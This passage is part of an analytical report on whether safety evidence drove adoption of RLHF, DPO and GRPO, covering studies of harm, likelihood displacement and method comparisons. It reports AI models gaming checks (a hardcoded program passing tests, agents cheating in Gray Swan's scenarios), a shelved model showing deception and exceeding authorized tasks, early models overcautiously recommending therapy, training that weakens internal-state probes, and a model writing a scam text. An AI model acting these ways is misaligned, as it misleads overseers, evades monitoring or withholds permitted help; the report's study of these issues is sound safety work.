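Many of the people who taught these techniques had also worked on the software or the models. Four people wrote Hugging Face's 2022 post, which recommended the libraries TRL, TRLX and RL4LMs. Leandro von Werra had created TRL, and Louis Castricato and Alex Havrilla worked on TRLX. The fourth, Lambert, draws examples from his own later models in his 2026 lecture, including a finding from Tülu 3 that DPO works better when some of the answers come from the model being trained.

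Zhu, who teaches the DeepLearning.AI course, is a professor at the University of Washington and a cofounder of Nexusflow. He was first author of Starling, a 2023 model whose developers tried DPO without success and chose a relative of PPO instead. His course still teaches DPO, alongside PPO and GRPO, so that one disappointing experiment evidently did not convince him that DPO was useless.

This overlap has advantages, because people who have trained models know which settings fail and often discuss problems that a newcomer would miss. Lambert shows students a training run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin between chosen and rejected answers widens, even though the chosen answers can become less probable. Hugging Face acknowledged in 2022, at the height of interest in ChatGPT, that models trained with RLHF could still produce harmful or false text without signalling uncertainty.

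People who build libraries also have reasons to recommend their own work, and their experience doesn't prevent mistakes, as the smol course shows. Writers without a library to promote were sometimes more skeptical. Huyen showed readers two answers from Anthropic's preference data to someone asking how to get a dog high, and said she preferred the one marked as worse. She had also written a section on RLHF's limitations, including biased preferences and the difficulty of evaluation, but saved it for another post because the first was too long.

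Overlap among the people behind the tutorials, libraries and models makes it harder to treat explainers as a separate cause of adoption. TRL's documentation credits Kashif Rasul with contributing its DPO trainer, and Rasul also coauthored the Zephyr paper. Hugging Face then taught DPO in the smol course, using TRL, and cited Meta's Llama models as proof that it worked. Hugging Face's documentation also refers users to outside tutorials, including Philipp Schmid's on SFT and Maxime Labonne's on ORPO. An engineer who reads a tutorial, installs the library and copies a released model's recipe may mistake the work of the same few people for agreement among three independent sources.

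## Whether evidence of safety benefit steered adoption

Explainers rarely reported measurements of harm, but the first labs to adopt RLHF didn't need explainers and measured harm themselves. If safety evidence steered adoption anywhere, it probably did so at these labs in 2022. It could have steered the adoption of DPO and GRPO only if developers had safety results before they adopted the methods, or later results strong enough to make them switch.

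### The safety case for RLHF

Much of the early work on RLHF came from safety researchers. OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT, and Anthropic set out to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Both companies published their test results months before ChatGPT came out, so safety evidence could have influenced what the labs did next.

InstructGPT's clearest gains were in truthfulness. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also found that it gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

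The results are weaker as evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. Among the largest models, contractors rated the output of the SFT-only model least toxic. They also liked it least, perhaps because much of it was very short or made little sense. Huyen noticed that made-up facts were also rarer after SFT alone than after the full process. On these two measures, OpenAI had evidence that post-training helped, but not that PPO added to the benefit.

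OpenAI also found harm difficult to measure. It first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. It kept narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content. On real customers' prompts, contractors answered yes too rarely to show a significant difference between models.

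Anthropic's evidence was more direct. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noted that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training and collected separate preference data for this purpose. For helpfulness, crowd workers chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers (red-teaming), such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the worse of two answers. The initial dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

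Models that Anthropic trained with RLHF on helpfulness data alone were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) also describes the model trained on both as significantly more harmless. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so a developer who rewarded only helpfulness would often have rewarded the more harmful answer.

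This is good evidence that RLHF can reduce harm, but the models being compared were trained with the same algorithm on different data. A company that followed Anthropic in using PPO but trained on ordinary chat preferences would have had little reason to expect the same benefit.

Bai and colleagues also reported that some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any distress, because cautious answers were an easy way to score well on red-teaming prompts. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores for large models, but their gender biases remained very similar to those of the underlying language models. The reward model also scored a confident, subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. The researchers did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty.

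Meta reported the largest improvements. According to *Llama 2* (2023), post-training cut the 70-billion-parameter model's toxic output on the ToxiGen test from 24.60% to 0.01%. Its share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 50% to 64%.

These figures reflect everything Meta did after the first stage of training. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on preventing toxicity during fine-tuning, lists several safety measures Meta used besides the basic algorithm. Meta trained the model on hostile prompts paired with safe answers and used a separate reward model for safety. It also had the model write answers under a safety instruction, then trained it to give those answers without the instruction.

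An outside test found a much smaller reduction in toxicity than the near elimination that Meta measured. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) gives a toxicity rate of 9.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 6.3% for its chat version, a reduction of about one-third. The two tests aren't directly comparable.

Safety evidence could therefore have been part of the reason frontier labs adopted RLHF, but it is hard to say how large a part, because the same training also made better products. Bai and colleagues argued that aligned models were likely to be easier to use and deploy, which left "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment", and a company could have accepted that argument for commercial reasons alone.

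### What developers knew about DPO and GRPO

Rafailov and colleagues mentioned safety as a goal when they introduced DPO, but their main experiments did not measure it. The three tasks were writing positive film reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and answering a single message from a user. The last task used 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, but GPT-4 judged how helpful the answers were. The researchers also listed open questions, including how DPO would work on much larger models and unfamiliar prompts, but did not ask whether it would make models less harmful.

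Early adopters could reasonably have expected DPO to make a model about as harmless as PPO would if both used Anthropic's data, because the two methods optimize the same RLHF objective. This expectation rested on a proof about ideal solutions rather than a test of trained models. It also did not extend to other datasets, including the one used to train the model that made DPO popular.

The Zephyr-Beta model came from a team called H4, for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", but Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they had not considered safety, including whether the model produced harmful outputs or illegal advice. They were mainly concerned with helpfulness. They called safety an important subject for future work and thought it would be harder to create suitable training data for it from other models' output.

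The few examples the researchers published fit that description. When they asked for a scam text message, both the SFT and DPO versions wrote one. The DPO version offered a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. The researchers thought adding red-teaming examples to the DPO data would probably help.

Zephyr-Beta scored 57.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 56.3% for Mistral's own chat model of the same size. This small lead is poor evidence that Zephyr-Beta is more honest, because its preference dataset, UltraFeedback, included prompts from that test.

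Tunstall and colleagues stated these limits in the paper's introduction, so developers who read it had no reason to treat Zephyr-Beta as evidence of safety. Its chat scores, low cost and public training recipe were much better reasons to copy it.

The early evidence for GRPO had even less to do with safety. DeepSeek introduced it to improve a math model and judged it by how many problems the model solved. Near the end of R1's training, DeepSeek also used GRPO for safety, with an added reward model trained on examples of safe and unsafe answers, but it could have used the same reward model with PPO.

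Meta reported that it chose DPO for Llama 3 because it required less computation and performed better. As with GRPO, safety doesn't appear to have decided the choice of algorithm, though this doesn't mean that Meta ignored it.

### Likelihood displacement

Later research on likelihood displacement, which Lambert calls "a subtle risk" of DPO, gave developers a safety reason to be careful with the method.

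Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbor's house. The chosen answer politely refuses and explains why, and the rejected answer refuses rudely. The reference model gives each a probability of 10%, which leaves 80% for all other answers, including instructions for breaking in. The table shows two possible results of DPO training with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| | Before training | Chosen answer rises | Chosen answer falls |
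|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability, chosen | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Change in log-probability, rejected | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Probability of chosen answer | 10% | 73.9% | 3.7% |
| Probability of rejected answer | 10% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Probability of all other answers | 80% | 25.6% | 96.3% |

The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has become less likely to give either refusal. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to other polite refusals. But if it goes to instructions for breaking in, training has made the model more dangerous even though the loss has improved.

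Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this can happen in practice. They used preference training to try to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

The effect also appeared in a much simpler setting, with one prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average across ten runs, and made "Yes" much more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, though much of the probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

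This happens because of how models represent words. A model has a list of numbers, or vector, for each word, and it scores a word by how well that vector matches the model's current internal state. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's.

As an invented example with two numbers per word, let "No" be (3, 0), "Never" be (4, 1) and "Yes" be (−3, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1). Moving the state by that amount changes the score of "No" by −3, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +3. This raises "No" by 2 points relative to "Never", as DPO is designed to do, but it also raises "Yes" by 6 points relative to "No". The subtraction mostly cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remainder happens to raise the score of the opposite answer.

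For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with what they call the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors across the chosen answer, $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Two identical answers score 0. If the vectors are perpendicular, the first term is zero and the score is negative. A higher score means more similar answers and a greater risk of displacement.

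Removing the pairs with the highest scores before training prevented the drop in safety in the refusal experiment. It also worked better than adding an SFT term to the training loss, which several other researchers had proposed. Switching to another DPO variant may not be enough, since similar displacement occurred with IPO in the one-word experiments.

An engineer could easily miss the problem, because TRL's guide used to say that a rising reward margin showed the model was improving, and the margin rises in both columns of the table. To notice it, the engineer would have to check the chosen answers' log-probabilities separately or test whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests.

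Razin and colleagues published their results more than 16 months after the DPO paper and after Meta had used the method for Llama 3. Later open models, including SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, still used DPO or something close to it, which suggests that evidence of a safety problem did little to slow DPO's spread. Their developers were not necessarily careless, because a developer can address the problem by choosing better preference pairs.

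### Training on general preferences

Most developers don't train a model specifically to refuse unsafe requests. They use general preference data and may assume that a model people prefer will also be safer. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested this assumption on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers from about 100,000 pairs in Anthropic's dataset, then applied PPO and DPO separately. The table gives averages across the models and both methods unless it separates them.

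| Quality | Test | Result after training | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Completing sentences that tend to provoke toxic text | No clear change | SFT raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Up 150% | SFT |
| Ethics | Failing to recognize 983 wrong actions as wrong | Down from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
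| Truthfulness | Answering 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing information a user had asked to keep private | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |

Only ethics clearly improved. Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain why they endorsed more stereotypes. The training data explains the toxicity result. Of the chosen answers, 5.7% were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT taught the models to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO taught them which of two answers was better.

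PPO and DPO had similar effects on these tests, so the results would have given developers little reason to choose one over the other. SFT, which nearly everyone uses, accounted for most of the increase in stereotypes and the loss of truthfulness.

The truthfulness result conflicts with Anthropic's, although the training data were related. Model size may be the reason. Anthropic found that RLHF improved truthfulness only in large models, and its largest had 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues warned against extending conclusions about alignment from small models to large ones. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models but did not test any. Their results are therefore most relevant to companies that fine-tune small models. These companies are also the most likely to rely on a tutorial and a public dataset.

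### Comparing methods on the same safety data

A fair test of whether one algorithm is safer than another would give each the same starting model and the same data. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* for PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model. They took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already trained with SFT on general instructions, then trained it with each method on a mixture of general preferences and about 11,000 safety examples.

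The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer when it should have refused. The first test used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the training data, and the other two used prompts from elsewhere. Best-of-16 sampling uses the SFT model with PPO's reward model.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 sampling | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
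| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

At the same settings, none of the safer models wrongly refused more than 2.2% of harmless prompts, so their safety did not come from refusing everything. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its safety judgments matched those of human experts 98.4% of the time.

These results are the strongest support for the view that safety explains adoption. PPO and DPO, the two methods that became standard, were much safer on unfamiliar prompts than two less widely used methods. The gap between DPO (2.6%) and ORPO (50.1%) is too large to dismiss, and the data can't explain it because all four methods used the same data.

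But the study appeared in 2025, when PPO and DPO were already standard, so it can't have caused their earlier success. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison early enough to do so. The ranking could also change with other settings. For example, Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's KL penalty to avoid false refusals, and ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's. The study did not include GRPO.

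DPO looks safe in Janiak and colleagues' study but dangerous in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, most likely because of how the training pairs were chosen. Janiak and colleagues paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the two usually had very different meanings, as Razin and colleagues recommend. The models' starting points also differed, and a model that already refuses most unsafe requests has more safety to lose.

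The most recent comparison, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026), does include GRPO, but it measures what happens inside models instead of how often they do harm. The researchers used TRL to train three small models on UltraFeedback with six methods. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

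KTO and GRPO made this distinction easier to detect, PPO and SimPO left it about the same, and DPO and ORPO made it harder to detect in two of the three models. Chat scores would not have revealed this for DPO, because the Llama model's average MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45, even as its preferences became harder to read. After ORPO, the score fell to 2.12.

This could matter to companies that monitor a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behavior. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier research in which DPO made toxicity harder to detect in a model's early layers and moved it to later ones. But a probe that detects which answer GPT-4 preferred does not test safety, and the study gives no reason to call GRPO safer than DPO.

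### Verifiable rewards and cheating

GRPO is best known for its use with verifiable rewards, which seem harder to exploit than a reward model. Bai and colleagues showed that reward models can be exploited. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train an assistant and the other to check the result. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores because the assistant had begun to exploit that model's mistakes.

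A check that a sum is right has no such mistakes to exploit, but many checks are less complete. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that finds the largest number in a list, and the check tries it on two lists whose largest numbers are 7 and 9. A program that recognizes those two lists and prints 7 or 9 would pass but fail on almost any other list. If it were the only one of four programs to pass, GRPO would give it an advantage of +1.73, the same as for a real solution, and training would make this kind of cheating more likely.

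PPO would reward the same program, because the flaw is in the check. Monitoring might not catch the problem either. Sinha and colleagues cite a study in which training on verifiable rewards changed models' internal states in ways that could weaken or evade probes, even when the models' behavior appeared to improve.

Current models cheat on tasks, some far more often than others. The public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security startup Gray Swan (December 2026) reports how often AI agents cheated in the company's own tests across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

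These figures can't show that OpenAI uses a safer algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say which algorithms they use, and the models also differ in size, training data and the checks used to reward them. The two Google models span most of the range. Google might have used the same algorithm for both and fixed faulty checks between them, or changed the algorithm and left the checks alone. To isolate the algorithm's effect, outsiders would need models that differ only in the algorithm, as in Janiak and colleagues' study.

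Gray Swan also published these results too late to explain why GRPO spread in 2025. The results could affect which model a customer buys, and so give developers a reason to reduce cheating, but they don't show which training method to use.

### Data, testing and release decisions

Someone who believes that labs take safety seriously could reply that safety depends mostly on which answers a developer rewards and how carefully it tests the result, more than on the choice of algorithm. A lab could then choose DPO because it is cheap and GRPO because it improves reasoning, and still use safety evidence to decide what data to collect and whether to release the model.

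Much of the evidence supports this reply. Anthropic got a far safer model by adding red-teaming data to the same kind of training. DPO made one model less likely to refuse unsafe requests and another much more likely to, apparently because they were trained on different preference pairs. Meta and DeepSeek both used separate reward models for safety.

Janiak and colleagues' results are the main reason not to dismiss the choice of loss function entirely. After training on the same safety data, one model answered half of the harmful prompts in DataAdvisor and another answered fewer than 1%. Data may matter more than the loss function, but a company that assumed the loss made no difference could end up with a much less safe model.

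Labs can also use safety tests to decide whether to release a model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

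This decision suggests that OpenAI took the tests seriously. But test results reflect a model's data and every stage of its training, so a poor result doesn't by itself show whether the training algorithm, the reward checks or something else was at fault. Frontier labs may also privately compare the safety of PPO, GRPO and newer methods. If they do, safety evidence could be influencing their choice of algorithm without outsiders being able to tell.

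Companies that fine-tune an open model rely partly on someone else's safety work, and their own training can undo it. In the 2024 toxicity study, Meta's post-training had reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's rate of toxic output from 7.8% to 4.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned the safer version, and the rate rose to 7.3%. When they fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model, its rate fell slightly, from 6.3% to 5.8%. A company can't tell in advance whether fine-tuning will make its own model more or less toxic, so it would have to test for harm afterward, whichever method it used.

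## Techniques that were easy but little used, or hard and widely used

PPO, DPO and GRPO each had tutorials, software and a well-known model trained with them by the time most developers adopted them, so several explanations fit their success. We can learn more from techniques that had only some of these advantages. If ease drives adoption, for example, a method simpler than DPO should have replaced it, and nobody should have kept using PPO.

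### Four variants of DPO

Many researchers tried to improve DPO in 2023 and 2024. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2024) lists problems that prompted these attempts, including a tendency to favor answers unlike those in the training data. Four of the best-known variants are IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. In the formulas below, $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are again the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers relative to the reference model.

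Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a limit on how far training separates the two answers. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ grows, so nothing in the loss tells the model to stop. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that removing the separate reward model also removed a safeguard against this, and that DPO can therefore end up with a model that always gives the same answer. IPO uses a squared error instead:

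$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target gap is 5, the same as the gap in the earlier moon example. IPO's loss on that pair would be zero, so it would not push the gap in either direction, while DPO's loss would still be 0.474. If the gap grew to 50, DPO's loss would fall to 0.007, but IPO's would rise to 2,025 and push the gap back down. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small artificial experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

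KTO needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Each answer is simply good or bad, and the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\Delta - z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \Delta))\big]$$

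Here $\Delta$ is the change in the answer's log-probability, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for good and bad answers, usually 1. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted in general, from prompts paired with answers to other prompts. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if a good answer's log-probability has risen by 2 and $z_0$ is 0, the loss is 0.45. If $z_0$ is also 2, the loss is 0.5, the same as before training, because the rise comes from general drift and not from learning what makes this answer good.

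Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drops both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model with SFT on chosen answers only and found that the rejected answers became more probable too. Their loss therefore adds a penalty to ordinary SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P_c - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{P_c/(1-P_c)}{P_r/(1-P_r)}\right)$$

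$P_c$ and $P_r$ are the average probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $P_c$ is 0.5 and $P_r$ is 0.4, the SFT part of the loss is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.511 before weighting. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty adds only 0.051 to the loss, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a small push away from rejected answers.

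Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model but keeps the SFT stage. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, noticed that DPO's implicit reward often disagrees with how likely the model is to write an answer. Among training pairs that the reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer was still more likely per token in almost half. SimPO trains on that likelihood directly:

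$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

$|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40. The chosen answer is less probable as a whole but has a higher average log-probability per token, −1.5 compared with −2. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the loss is 0.474. Without the division by length, Meng and colleagues' models wrote long, repetitive text.

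The table includes the number of libraries that offer each method, out of the nine that Hugging Face compared in March 2026.

| Method | Change from DPO | Libraries | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 5 | Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2, Llama 3 and many others |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap | 2 | None well known |
| KTO | Needs no pairs | 2 | Mainly the researchers' own |
| ORPO | No reference model or separate SFT stage | 2 | Mistral-ORPO, Zephyr 141B |
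| SimPO | No reference model, divides by length | 2 | Versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B |

### Why simpler methods did not replace DPO

If ease of use determined adoption, ORPO and SimPO should have displaced DPO as DPO had displaced PPO. Cost and quality also favored SimPO in 2024, when its published scores were the best of the group. If developers were instead imitating famous models, they would have stayed with DPO until one of those models was trained with something else. There was little safety evidence about any of the variants at the time.

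Developers mostly stayed with DPO. Among open models from 2025 that still trained on fixed preference data, SmolLM 3, Olmo 3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3 all used DPO or a close variant. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, calls SimPO "one of the most popular preference optimization methods", but this refers to its popularity among researchers, who also use it as a baseline.

Difficulty can't explain why these variants of DPO were little used. TRL offered IPO and a form of KTO from December 2023, before the KTO paper came out. It still lists ORPO and SimPO as experimental, but users can run them. Missing support in the other libraries compared here partly explains the low use, since OpenRLHF and torchtune offer DPO but none of the variants.

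A better explanation is that the variants saved little. By the earlier arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing PPO with DPO cuts memory from 252 GB to 126 GB, but also removing the reference model only cuts it to 112 GB. Meng and colleagues measured a similar memory saving of 10%, along with a 20% saving in running time. They acknowledge in a footnote that DPO could be as memory-efficient as SimPO if the software ran the reference model separately. Lambert recommends doing this by calculating the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is a small share of the memory needed to train a model of that size.

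The variants also had drawbacks. SimPO has an extra setting, $\gamma$, and works best with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, at least 20 times DPO's usual value. Because it has no reference model, it can also drift or become unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times DPO's. A team that had spent months tuning DPO would have had to tune again to switch to a variant.

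Nor was the gain in quality clear. Each paper found that its own method won:

- In the KTO paper, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of school math problems and DPO 40.0%, starting from Zephyr's SFT model.
- In the SimPO paper, KTO did worse than DPO in all four setups on the AlpacaEval 2 chat test, by as much as 33.1% to 40.3%. So did IPO and ORPO.
- In the ORPO paper, the best ORPO model scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-Beta, but the two were practically tied on MT-Bench.

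Some of the baselines were weak. When Hong and colleagues applied SFT and then DPO to Llama 2, the result was too poor to evaluate, though months earlier the Tülu 2 team had trained good DPO models from Llama 2. Meng and colleagues tuned every baseline and concluded that many variants had no advantage over standard DPO. They did find an advantage for SimPO, but Li's later experiments found no consistent one. Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote that no single loss is best in every setting, which is sensible but gives engineers little reason to switch.

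Imitation probably helped DPO keep its lead. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, recorded in February 2024, Lambert said that he takes a new method seriously only after it produces a model that people actually use, and that interest spreads quickly once a popular model uses it. But SimPO and ORPO also produced notable models. In April 2024, Hugging Face, Argilla and the Korean university KAIST used ORPO for Zephyr 141B, a much larger successor to the model that made DPO popular. That September, the SimPO version of Gemma 2 ranked first among models with under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. Neither model had a comparable effect. Imitation could still account for this if neither was famous enough, but that explains very little if fame is judged by the outcome.

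Castricato's other example in the interview was implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which also trains on a fixed dataset. His team added it to TRLX, which he had helped build, before DPO existed. He credited TRLX with most of ILQL's use and didn't think anyone else in open source was using it. He argued that if ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, it "would have been the DPO that everyone uses". But he conceded that ILQL was more complicated than DPO and had stability problems, so timing was not its only disadvantage. ILQL still fits the finding that library support alone does little for adoption, as does GRPO's year of little use before R1.

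KTO may be more popular than one would guess from the released models trained with it. It suits a company whose product has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and such a company has no reason to publish the data or the model. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers and KTO still beat DPO, which is useful if most users only click when something goes wrong. In 2024 Lambert wondered whether KTO would spread this way "behind the scenes" at startups, but nobody has published the figures that would settle the question.

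### Constitutional AI and Safe RLHF

If safety evidence drove adoption, methods designed for safety should have been adopted especially widely. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. It replaces human judgments about harm with written principles that a model applies.

Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbor's house, and a model trained only to be helpful gives instructions. The developer shows the model its answer and a principle, such as one against helping with crime, and asks it to criticize the answer. The model writes that the instructions could help a burglar, then revises the answer into a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning on many such revisions produces a model that is less harmful at the start of the second stage. In that stage, this model writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model picks the one that better fits a principle.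 Anthropic combined these choices with human preferences about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and then used it for reinforcement learning.

The imitation view also predicts success for this method, because Claude is famous and Anthropic published how the method works. The cost view predicts that developers will copy the use of a model's judgments, which are cheaper than people's, and leave out whatever doesn't improve their product.

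The narrower prediction was right. Preference data from AI models became normal in open post-training, starting with UltraFeedback, and Lambert now tells students that AI feedback works as well as human feedback. But UltraFeedback's criteria mostly measured quality, and the Zephyr team trained on it without considering safety. Developers had therefore adopted AI feedback without a constitution, though Anthropic still trains Claude on one.

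Difficulty doesn't explain why developers left out Constitutional AI, because Hugging Face published a tutorial in February 2024. It applied the method to a Mistral model, with code in the Alignment Handbook. The second stage used DPO, with the revised answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one. This removed the reinforcement learning and made the method little harder than Zephyr's recipe. Castricato was also working on an open dataset, OpenCAI, at his startup. Neither project led to an open model as influential as Zephyr-Beta. Some developers may use written principles to generate safety data without calling it Constitutional AI, so the method could be more influential than it appears.

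In the same interview, Castricato said many newcomers told him they had put a safety dataset into their training mix and hoped for good behavior, without really knowing what the dataset contained. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that people wanted safer models and did not compare methods for making them.

Researchers at Peking University published Safe RLHF in October 2023. They asked raters separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful, then trained two models on the results. A reward model $R$ scores helpfulness, and a cost model $C$ scores harm, with positive costs for unsafe answers. The training goal is

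$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

where $d$ is the average harm that the developer will accept. In practice, the algorithm maximizes $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

Suppose instructions for the break-in have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The instructions score higher, 3 to 1, when $\lambda$ is 0, but the refusal scores higher, 2 to 1, when $\lambda$ is 1. The scores are equal when $\lambda$ is two-thirds. Ordinary RLHF with one reward model fixes this trade-off in advance through the mix of data, which is why some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy to anyone in distress.

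Safe RLHF requires a harder version of PPO, which adds the cost model and a second value model to predict costs, for a total of six networks. By the earlier arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 378 GB of memory, three times as much as with DPO.

The Peking University team released its code, its data and a series of 7-billion-parameter models called Beaver. Other researchers have reused the data widely, including Janiak and colleagues in their comparison of alignment methods. Few people outside research used the algorithm, and Hugging Face compared nine libraries without listing it as a method in any of them. This is only weak evidence against the safety view, because a method this hard to run would probably have had few users anyway. Constitutional AI is the better test, since it had an easier version and a famous model.

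### Online reinforcement learning at frontier labs

Online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training, is the opposite case. If ease of use determined adoption, labs should have given up PPO once DPO offered most of the benefit with much less work. They should have kept it if they chose by cost and quality instead, and PPO gave better results at a price they could afford.

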